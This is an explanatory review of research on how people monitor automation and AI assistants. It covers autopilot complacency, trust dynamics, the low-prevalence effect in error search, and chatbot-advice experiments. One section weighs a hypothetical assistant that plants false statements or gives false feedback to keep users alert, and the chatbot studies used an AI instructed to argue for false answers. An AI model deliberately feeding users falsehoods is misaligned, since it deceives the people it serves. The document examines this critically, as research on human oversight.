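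Older experiments disagree on whether people notice failures faster when they control a system by hand or when they monitor automation. In 1977 Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility. The pilots were quicker to spot a failure on an axis that the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves, and the only failures they missed altogether were on axes under manual control. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the opposite in a simpler tracking task, where people who steered by hand noticed changes faster than people who watched a computer steer. Gawron quotes the engineer William Rouse on how both results could be true. Manual control helps if people can feel cues about the fault and have attention to spare for them. Otherwise it only adds work, as it would for pilots landing in zero visibility, who have no attention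 to spare.

Whether people notice an automation failure depends at least as much on the kind of failure as on who is monitoring. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron summarises, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot simply stopped responding, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. An autopilot that has stopped responding looks the same as a working one until the aircraft needs a correction. The GPS failure on the Royal Majesty was similarly hard to notice.

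Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned of coming conflicts between aircraft. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and found the job less demanding. But when it failed to warn of a conflict, they were less likely to spot that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it.

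*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested simulated air traffic control with two kinds of automation at once, one of which does more of the controller's job than the other. It concludes that the simpler aid can be useful when the more advanced one fails, provided that the simpler aid is still right. If both fail, having two aids may be worse than having one.

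The worst results in this literature come from drivers. In 1999 Dick de Waard and colleagues had 20 people ride in a simulated car on an automated highway, where computers kept the cars in close formation. In one ride the system failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid getting far too close to another car. De Waard reports in *Automatisch rijden*, a lecture on automated driving, that half of them never responded. This is weak evidence about the effect of long runs of success, because the drivers had spent only a few rides with the system and no comparison group had a car with a worse record. They may have trusted the system from the start, or they may not have understood that taking over was their job.

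A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as machines take over more of a task, people perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Most of the data came from novices in laboratories. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations and did not find it. Specialists still argue about why. One possibility is that a trained crew, with procedures and several people watching, has more ways to notice a failure than a student alone at a screen.

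### Where the attention goes

The standard explanation of these results is that attention is limited, so someone with three tasks has to choose what to look at. The joystick and the fuel pumps need constant action, and the person sees at once when either goes wrong. The gauges usually need no action, so the person looks at them less and less. On this account, complacency occurs only when tasks compete for attention, and Parasuraman and his colleagues found that it disappeared when they removed the other tasks. Much of it might also be sensible, since an ideal observer would check a reliable gauge only occasionally.

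Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, had people drive a simulator with and without automation and then gave them a surprise memory test about billboards along the road. With the automation on, people looked at the billboards more and remembered them better. Their attention had shifted from supervising the car to the scenery.

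People can miss failures even when the relevant information is in front of them. In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues moved the gauges on top of the joystick task so that participants had them in view all the time. People with constant automation still missed failures. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin later found something similar with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped the readings that would have exposed it, but others had called up those readings and still followed the aid. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". It makes counting clicks or glances an unreliable way to measure checking, because people can look at a reading without taking it in.

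There is also little support for the attention account's prediction that people who shift attention from the gauges to other tasks will do better at those tasks. In the 1992 report, people with constant automation neglected the gauges but were no better with the joystick than people who watched the gauges. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, found that automation made simulated air traffic control feel easier and left people less engaged, without improving their work on the parts they still did by hand. These results suggest that at least some of the freed attention is not put to good use.

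*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a 2018 experiment, found that how much people's minds wandered did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If that is right, any long watch produces mind wandering, as it does fatigue and boredom, and mind wandering can't explain why a machine's record affects how closely people monitor it.

### Is it trust?

The everyday explanation for complacency is that people come to trust a system that keeps succeeding, and then stop checking it carefully. In the best-known study of how trust changes, published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the pumps to automatic controllers or operate them by hand, and after each trial they rated how much they trusted the system. When the researchers introduced a fault, trust fell at once, then recovered more slowly over several trials.

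Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. In simplified form it is

*T*ₜ = *a* × *T*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *P*ₜ − *c* × *F*ₜ,

where *T*ₜ is trust on trial *t*, *P*ₜ is how well the plant performed, *F*ₜ is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if not, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The first term does most of the work. Because part of the previous trial's trust carries over, a loss fades gradually. If *a* were 0.6, say, 60 per cent of the loss from one fault would remain after one good trial and 22 per cent after three. Trust also grows this way. It climbs quickly at first and then approaches a ceiling, so that with the same *a* the eleventh success in a row adds next to nothing. If checking followed trust of this kind, most of the harm from a run of correct answers would come early, and the fiftieth answer would be little more dangerous than the fifteenth.

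In a second study, in 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted their own skill. Someone with little confidence in her own judgement may therefore rely on a system she rates as mediocre.

The link between reported trust and actual checking is weaker. Bailey found that trust rose with reliability and that people who reported more trust monitored worse, but few experiments have measured both trust and attention. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* set out to pool the data because findings were scarce and because its authors had seen hints in their own earlier experiments that people who trust automation more look at it less.

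Even a solid correlation between trust and missed failures would not show which comes first. In the near-perfect automation experiment, people who missed the failures trusted the system more afterwards, and people who caught them trusted it less. As far as the people who missed them knew, the system had worked flawlessly. If an experimenter asks about trust only at the end, careless people will therefore report more of it even if trust did not contribute to their carelessness, so experimenters need to ask before the failure.

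Bowden and her colleagues gave everyone in their experiment automation that failed just once, but told some people to expect high reliability at that point in the session and others to expect lower reliability. People who expected lower reliability were more likely to catch the failure. Trust was higher among those told to expect high reliability, and it rose with time on the task before the failure. This is about the cleanest evidence available that beliefs about a machine affect what people catch. Because those beliefs came from a briefing, though, the experiment shows that trust from the start lowered the catch rate, but not that the growth in trust during the task alone made anyone miss the failure.

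Some people may be inclined to rely on machines. In the early 1990s Indramani Singh and colleagues wrote a 20-item questionnaire to measure this, with items such as whether cash machines save people time. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a test with 40 students in which high scorers monitored automation worse than low scorers. But the high scorers were also worse at the joystick task, which was not automated. The students' scores also correlated with their scores on questionnaires about everyday absent-mindedness (0.71) and proneness to boredom (0.60). A scale that overlaps this much with absent-mindedness is a poor measure of trust, and the high scorers may have been easily distracted.

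### After the first failure

If people miss automation failures because they have never seen one, the first failure should be the hardest to catch, and seeing it should make them more alert to the next. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and found the effect in some experiments but not in others. Results from the studies described so far are just as mixed.

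In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, the aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to catch the first failure, but about the same time to catch the second. The aided students barely improved, from 28.2 to 26.0 seconds. The gap closed because fatigue slowed the unaided students, which made the results look like a first-failure effect, as though the aided students had learned from the first failure.

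In the 1992 report, the people with constant automation experienced at least 20 failures and kept missing them. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The group did better then, but still not as well as the people whose automation had varied. Victor Riley found even less reaction to failures in the 1990s. His participants sorted characters into letters and digits and could hand that job to an automatic system. The share who used the system did not fall after it failed, and when he repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept it on the whole time it was failing.

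Manzey's group, however, found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. The two sets of results may not conflict. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and in the flight simulation participants missed most failures. In the Berlin experiments participants had to act on a diagnosis, and if it was wrong the fault remained, which gave them a kind of ground-truth feedback. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment seems to have varied feedback while holding everything else fixed.

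### Practice and training

Practice alone does little to improve monitoring. After four sessions with the flight simulation, the constant-automation group was still far behind the other group at monitoring, and in Bailey's experiments more experience made monitoring worse. Years on the job did not protect the pilots and controllers from complacency either. This makes sense if people practise with a machine that works, because they gain nothing by checking it.

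In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had some participants take over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, then hand them back. Before the change, everyone was missing most of the failures. Afterwards, the participants who had done the task by hand caught more failures than those who had not. This improvement is hard to explain as recovery from fatigue, because the manual task was extra work. It may have made participants reconsider how reliable the automation was, or reminded them what a failure looks like.

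Another way is to let people see the machine fail while they are learning to use it. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey tried this with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operators could test the diagnosis first by calling up readings. The researchers knew which readings a full test of each kind of fault required, so they could measure complacency as the gap between the readings a person needed and the readings that person looked at. This measure largely meets the demand for a standard. It also counts checks separately from errors, which few of the earlier experiments did.

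In one experiment, half of the participants trained with a diagnostic aid that was sometimes wrong, and the other half with one that was always right. The first group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of them. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the main experiment, most of those who followed it had checked little. Many others had also checked too little but did not follow the wrong diagnosis.

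Experiencing failures therefore reduces complacency, at least for the length of a laboratory study. With 24 people, the experiment was far too small to estimate how many wrong repairs the training would prevent, and it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts once the aid is always right again. If trust recovers as Lee and Moray's equation predicts, a few failures on the first day should matter less as successes accumulate, and people would have to keep encountering failures for the effect to last.

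### From gauges to AI answers

People caught nearly every failure when monitoring the gauges was their only task, but this doesn't show that full attention is enough to catch errors in AI answers. A stray pointer is visibly wrong, whereas a false citation can look correct, so a lawyer may miss it even when she reads a memo with her full attention.

The flight simulation also gave people ten seconds to react, while someone reading an AI's answer can usually take as long as they like. Many of the laboratory misses are failures to look in time. The user of an AI assistant decides whether a check is worth ten minutes, so the time and effort of checking matter more. Bahner's life-support task is the classic experiment closest to this situation, because participants chose how much evidence to view before they acted.

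The distinction between automation's oversights and its false alarms probably carries over better to AI assistants. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise three displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. People missed the automation's oversights about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. The results of the near-perfect automation experiment were in the same direction. Readers are therefore likely to miss gaps in an assistant's answer more often than fabrications.

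How much of the work the person does may also matter. Gawron describes an experiment with 30 maritime students in which one group got a diagnosis from a fully automatic system, and the other had to enter readings before the system gave its advice. The advice was the same, but the students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. Someone who types one sentence into an assistant and receives a finished report is in the same position as the first group.

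The oldest result, from 1993, is that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. It is also the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Their uneven reliability should keep users alert by this result, but participants in the experiment could see the automation getting better and worse, because a missed fault moved a pointer in front of them. Foroughi's 96 participants had three displays of quite different quality side by side and still divided their attention about equally among them. If people do not distinguish good displays from bad ones when the failures are on the screen, a user who rarely learns which answers were wrong has little chance of telling which topics an assistant knows.

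## Experiments on finding rare errors

In the cockpit simulations, people often missed a failure because they were looking at something else. A lawyer who reads every line of an assistant's memo avoids that problem, but she may still miss a false line because false lines are rare. People miss a larger share of the targets in a search when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. In a search for errors in an assistant's answers, prevalence is the error rate.

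### Searching pictures

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. In older experiments on rare signals, the signal appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it, but in searches like this one, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays up until the searcher chooses to move on. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that each correct answer that a picture had no target led people to give up a little sooner on the next one, until they were stopping too soon to find a target.

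Fleck and Mitroff proposed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people had seen many of the missed targets but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, food and clothes. Half the participants had an extra key for reversing their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed without the extra key | Tools missed with the key, before corrections | Tools missed with the key, after corrections |
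|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the effect. The 4 and 10 per cent in the last column do not differ significantly, but with ten people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The task also made slips likely, since participants judged 1,400 pictures in under three seconds each.

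Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with harder searches, in which people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct or had to confirm their answers. Fleck and Mitroff had also doubted that rarity explained misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

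The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two readings differed in more than prevalence. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed that every patient was real, so hasty keypresses are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, a person can miss an error because she is poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones (low sensitivity) or because she needs a lot of evidence before she objects (a strict criterion).

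Suppose we score how strongly a reader suspects that each answer is wrong. Correct answers score 0 on average and wrong answers score 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, 2. If she objects to every answer that scores above 1, she misses 16 per cent of the errors and objects to 16 per cent of the correct answers.

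That criterion is sensible if half of the answers are wrong. Suppose the assistant improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong. If she keeps the same criterion, she will miss about 3 errors but object to about 155 correct answers, so nine out of ten of her objections will be mistaken. Most people would start to demand more evidence before objecting. The table shows what happens if she does, with her sensitivity still at 2.

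| Criterion | Share of errors missed | Errors missed, out of 20 | Correct answers she objects to, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.2 | 155.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 10.0 | 22.3 |
| 2.95 | 83% | 16.6 | 1.6 |

The criterion in the bottom row gives the fewest mistakes of both kinds together, about 18. In general, if *d* is her sensitivity, *r* the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and *s* how many times worse it is to miss an error than to object needlessly, the best criterion is

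*d*/2 + ln(*r*/*s*)/*d*.

Here *r* is 49. The best criterion is 2.95 when *s* is 1, and it returns to 1 when *s* is 49. A reader who misses 83 per cent of errors is therefore doing the right thing if a missed error is no worse than a needless query, but she is complacent if a missed error is 49 times worse, even if she reads every word.

In experiments, rarity mainly changes people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a common sign of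 publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

Feedback made the shift larger. When people learn after every picture whether they were right, they mostly hear that there was nothing to find, which teaches them that targets are rare. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. This complicates the case for ground-truth feedback, which shows a user the errors she missed but usually confirms that there was nothing to catch. People who use an AI assistant often never learn whether an answer was right, so they may shift their criterion less than people in a laboratory.

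Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, though, and still found an effect as large as the one from 2005, but they did tell participants before each set of pictures how common the tools would be. Expecting targets to be rare seems to matter more than where that expectation comes from. A run of correct answers or an advertisement could create it. These experiments don't show how much a run adds by itself, because a search with rare targets always contains long runs without a target.

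Simple fatigue is a less likely cause. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants searched for the rare tools first and half searched for them last, and the order made no systematic difference. Mind wandering is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of misses at low prevalence. Someone whose mind has wandered may answer "nothing there" to everything, which lowers both her false alarms and her correct detections and so can look like a stricter criterion in the data. If mind wandering is the cause, changing what people expect to find will not help much.

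### A field experiment with blood cells

Companies that train AI systems often pay people to label rare things, such as fraud or signs of disease, and their misses end up as errors in the training data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The users had to pick out blasts, a cancerous kind of white blood cell.

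Two thirds of the images stood for ordinary work, and participants got no feedback on these. A fifth of them showed blasts. The other third had known answers and came with feedback. About half of the participants saw blasts in a fifth of the feedback images, and the rest saw them in half. In each group, some people answered yes or no to whether the cell was a blast, and others used a slider to give the probability that it was.

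Participants whose feedback images were 20 per cent blasts missed 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts in their ordinary work and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 per cent of the other cells. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, so the two error rates were much closer. The ordinary work was the same for everyone, so this is good evidence that misses depend on what people expect. However, blasts made up 20 per cent of the ordinary work, which is hardly rare, and the experiment did not vary that share.

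Epping and colleagues used an earlier experiment to examine the effect of prevalence itself. In that experiment, 96 students classified the same kind of cells. The share of blasts ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and the researchers told the students the share before each set. The students missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts at 10 per cent prevalence, and fewer as blasts became more common.

Once people miss more than half of the targets, majority voting makes things worse. If each of three people independently catches an error with probability *q*, at least two of them catch it with probability

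*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*).

If three people judge independently and each catches 80 per cent of errors, a majority vote will catch 90 per cent, but if each catches 30 per cent, it will catch only 22 per cent. When Epping and colleagues drew groups of up to seven judgments from the students' data, larger groups missed more blasts at 10 per cent prevalence, though they missed fewer in the other conditions. Real colleagues' judgments are not independent, and if they all expect errors to be rare, they will tend to miss the same ones. A firm that has three people review an assistant's work could instead act on any single objection. That would catch more errors, but the firm would also have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

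The sliders offered a better way to pool. In the groups whose feedback images were 20 per cent blasts, the combined yes-or-no votes of nine people missed 28 per cent of blasts. Averaging nine probabilities instead gave a much lower miss rate. The researchers then recalibrated the probabilities, using the images with known answers to learn how far people's estimates were off. If *p* is the stated probability, the corrected probability *f* satisfies

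ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*,

where the known answers determine *α* and *β*. In one sample of the pooled labels, about 75 per cent of the cells that a group had given a 29 to 43 per cent chance of being blasts really were blasts. Raising those estimates above 50 per cent turned many misses into catches. After this correction the groups missed about 9 per cent of blasts and wrongly flagged only about 3 per cent of other cells.

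Applying the same correction only to individuals backfired, and they missed around 60 per cent. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 67 with known answers, and about 13 of those showed blasts, which is too few to estimate a personal bias well. The 9 per cent result came from correcting each person first and then the group. It suggests that people who vote no often still have a useful suspicion about a rare target, and that a reviewer's "probably fine, but I'd give it a one in three chance of being wrong" is worth writing down.

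### Bursts and planted targets

In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of them improved the detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 X-rayed bags without feedback, and 2 per cent of the bags contained a target. Ten times along the way, they got a burst of 40 bags with feedback, and half of those bags contained a target. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

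The method also worked on newly trained airport screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they found more weapons in a set of bags that contained many, and still did better on the next set, when weapons were rare again. Sensitivity also improved in that study. But Chen and Howe warn that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

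Many countries require airports to plant targets all the time. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and when the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was fake. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets could directly improve the search for real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the pictures. Adding 50 pictures with feedback helped the students find more of the real Ts. For about half the students, the extra pictures were scattered through the task, as at airports, and all of them contained a T. For the others, the extra pictures came in a single burst and only half contained a T. The benefit was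 about the same either way.

When people searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye-tracking in a further experiment, in which 80 per cent of the planted targets were of one kind, showed why. People looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, and did not inspect more of each picture. If the same holds for an assistant's errors, planting fabricated citations would teach users to check citations but leave them just as likely to miss a wrong date.

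Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Australian screening. In place of the second reading, each participant saw extra images with fake tumours, which raised the prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent without adding to the overall workload. The researchers told participants about the fakes because they thought a clinic could not deceive its professionals. With realistic images, participants probably found more tumours, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and participants became no better at telling images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were students, and only 13 or 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the increase in tumours found is uncertain.

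### Should an AI assistant plant errors?

An assistant could in principle copy the airport software by occasionally inserting a false statement and revealing it if the user doesn't object. This might keep users' criterion low by changing what they expect, and the inserted errors could also be used to measure how often users catch them.

Raising an assistant's error rate from 2 to 10 per cent by planting errors would mean adding them to 80 of every 1,000 answers, or four planted errors for each real one. Even if the user caught 80 per cent of the planted errors, she would miss 16, almost as many as the 20 errors the assistant makes by accident.

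Planting errors in an assistant's answers is riskier than showing fake guns on an airport scanner's screen, because a user may copy a planted error into an email within seconds. In Evans's study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and the researchers kept planted cases out of the official records, so a missed one did no harm. An assistant would instead have to tell its user about the errors she missed before she acted on them. Even then, she might half-remember the false statement or wonder which of last week's answers were tests.

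Another, simpler objection to planted errors is that the assistant would knowingly tell its users false things. Becker and colleagues concluded from a final experiment that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Planted errors would thus work by making the assistant seem less reliable than it is. Researchers have also reduced the low-prevalence effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that false feedback worked again. An assistant that did this would be lying to its users about their own work.

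Telling people in advance that errors will be planted removes much of the dishonesty, and Chen and Howe's participants shifted their criterion even though they knew about the fakes. The false alarms would remain, and so would the risk of a planted error getting into real work. A separate session with old documents, labelled as practice, avoids both the deception and that risk. It would probably need repeating often, because the effect of a burst fades quickly.

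### From pictures to text

None of these experiments asked people to judge whether a statement was true. The change in criterion is the finding most likely to carry over to text, because it has appeared in searches of letters, bags, mammograms and blood cells, among both experts and students. Hasty key presses matter less for text, because someone reading a memo can go back and change her mind.

When people check text, their sensitivity depends partly on whether they look things up. A radiologist reading a mammogram has all of its evidence in view, but a lawyer has to open the source to recognise a well-made fake citation. Her criterion determines how suspicious she must be before she does that. If rare errors raise that threshold, she loses evidence that would have raised her sensitivity, so rarity could increase misses more in text than in images.

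It is also unclear what counts as rare in a document. If 2 per cent of an assistant's sentences are wrong, and errors fall independently, 64 per cent of its 50-sentence memos contain at least one. A reader should therefore expect an error in a typical memo, even though any given sentence is probably correct. Some kinds of error are also rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. But if rarity was the main reason, a user who often catches an assistant's clumsy phrasing could still be poor at catching a rarer error, such as an invented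 statute.

A direct test would give all readers AI-written memos or code containing the same set of errors, with many additional errors for some readers and almost none for others. Researchers would have to record both the errors readers caught and the correct passages they objected to, in order to separate sensitivity (how well readers distinguish errors from correct passages) from criterion (how readily they object). They would also have to count how often readers opened a source or ran the code, to show whether readers who missed an error had looked for evidence of it.

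## Experiments with repeated advice from AI

People in chatbot experiments, like users of an AI assistant, read a fluent argument and have to decide whether to believe it. Most of these experiments give everyone a similar mixture of right and wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instead gave different people advisers with different records, to test whether a run of correct answers makes people more likely to accept a wrong one.

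### Five conversations with an adviser

Students at a US university first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question was which is smoother for its size, the Earth or a billiard ball. The students did no better than chance.

Each student then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. They warned the students that the adviser might not always be correct. The conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

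For the first four conversations, the researchers picked questions on which the student had been most confident, two that the student had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while 128 students in the second got no such feedback.

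| Adviser's record over four conversations | Accepted its fifth answer, with feedback | Accepted its fifth answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, the adviser's record affected how often they accepted its answers. When the always-right adviser disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 80 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 95 per cent of the time in the fourth. In the fifth, it argued for a false answer with some of the students, and 96 per cent of those students accepted it.

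That last figure comes from only 24 students, of whom 23 gave in, so the true share could be as low as 79 per cent. Students' minds were also easy to change on the fifth question, because the researchers had picked it from those each student was least sure about. Average confidence in the original answer was 21 per cent. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, since someone with no confidence might as well toss a coin. On that assumption, about 40 per cent of the students would have switched anyway.

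Many students relied on an adviser they said they did not trust. Of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61 per cent still accepted its fifth answer, although the group later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

### What people learn without feedback

In the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Without being told the correct answers, the students evidently could not tell whether the earlier advice had been right, or did not act on the difference.

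Because the first two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they assigned feedback at random. It had 420 students and a much harder test of persuasion. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3 per cent of students would have switched by chance. Half of the students had no conversation and saw a one-line hint from "an experimental AI assistant" stating which answer was correct.

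| Adviser | Accepted the false answer, with feedback | Accepted the false answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

As before, the record affected people who got feedback but made no reliable difference to people who did not. It also affected people who saw only hints, and on the main measure its effect on them was not reliably smaller. Learning that following an assistant has worked is therefore enough for its record to matter, even if the user has built no rapport with it.

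The students without feedback showed some sensitivity to errors. In the first four conversations, when they felt sure of their own answers and the adviser disagreed, they switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent of the time if it was wrong. But resisting an adviser's false answers did not make students warier of its next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user who dismisses an odd answer from an assistant may never count it as an error, and the assistant will still seem to have made no mistakes.

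Some earlier research found that people could judge an adviser without feedback. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to guess the dates of historical events using advice given as a best guess and a range. People could recognize a poor adviser from a guess that was several centuries off or a very wide range. These clues are missing when an adviser only picks between two answers, and a chatbot can make an implausible answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

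### Trust that starts high

Most people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues accepted the adviser's answers from the first conversation, and mainly evidence of error changed that. The researchers had expected something like a simple account of complacency, in which people start out cautious and trust an assistant more with each success. In the first experiment, students who knew that their adviser had a perfect record were 5 percentage points more likely to accept its fifth answer than students who got no feedback, while those who knew that it had always been wrong were 28 points less likely to.

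A fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, had similar results. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was right either every time or half the time. When the AI adviser first disagreed with people, it persuaded 83 per cent of them. By the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90 per cent if it had been right every time and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. The rise from 83 to 90 per cent was too small to rule out chance, but the AI lost much of its influence after two errors in four answers.

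Human advisers persuaded only half of their partners in the first conversation, and that share stayed the same even after the advisers had been right every time. They may have got little credit for being right because they explained their answers badly. For example, one told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

These results are more consistent with trust that was high from the start than with trust that grows over a run of successes. Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to operators of a simulated juice plant, allows for this, because trust that starts near its maximum can fall much further than it can rise. Fatigue can't explain the differences between groups, since everyone had the same number of short conversations.

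But a good record probably does make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. The starting figure of 83 per cent in the fourth experiment is too high for a fair comparison, because the adviser happened to be right in most of the first disagreements, and true answers are easier to argue for. When the researchers compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfect record raised acceptance of its answers from 74 to 90 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and with a different baseline the rise was no longer statistically significant.

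The gap was larger in the third experiment. Among students whose adviser had been right every time until its final answer, 67 per cent of those who got feedback accepted that false answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who got no feedback. With about 50 students in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although this was not one of the planned tests either. Some of it may come from self-doubt, because students also learned from the feedback that two of their surest answers had been wrong.

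Initial confidence may explain why the good record mattered more in the third experiment than in the first. Students who were unsure of their answers accepted nearly anything, so a good record could hardly make them more trusting. Students who were sure of their answers resisted the adviser until they learned that it was always right. If this holds outside the laboratory, a run of answers confirmed as correct is most dangerous for people who know the subject, such as a tax lawyer who at first argues with the assistant. People asking about something unfamiliar might accept a wrong answer from the start.

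### How far the result carries

Four correct answers is a very short run, and by the formula for the upper limit it is compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent. Regular users of an assistant may see hundreds of answers over several months. Five conversations could easily be too few to show trust growing slowly, or users getting bored of checking an assistant that never seems to be wrong.

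The participants also couldn't check the advice, because Jones and colleagues told them not to use outside sources and excluded anyone who admitted doing so. The experiments therefore measure overreliance, but they can't show whether a good record would have stopped people from looking up the answers.

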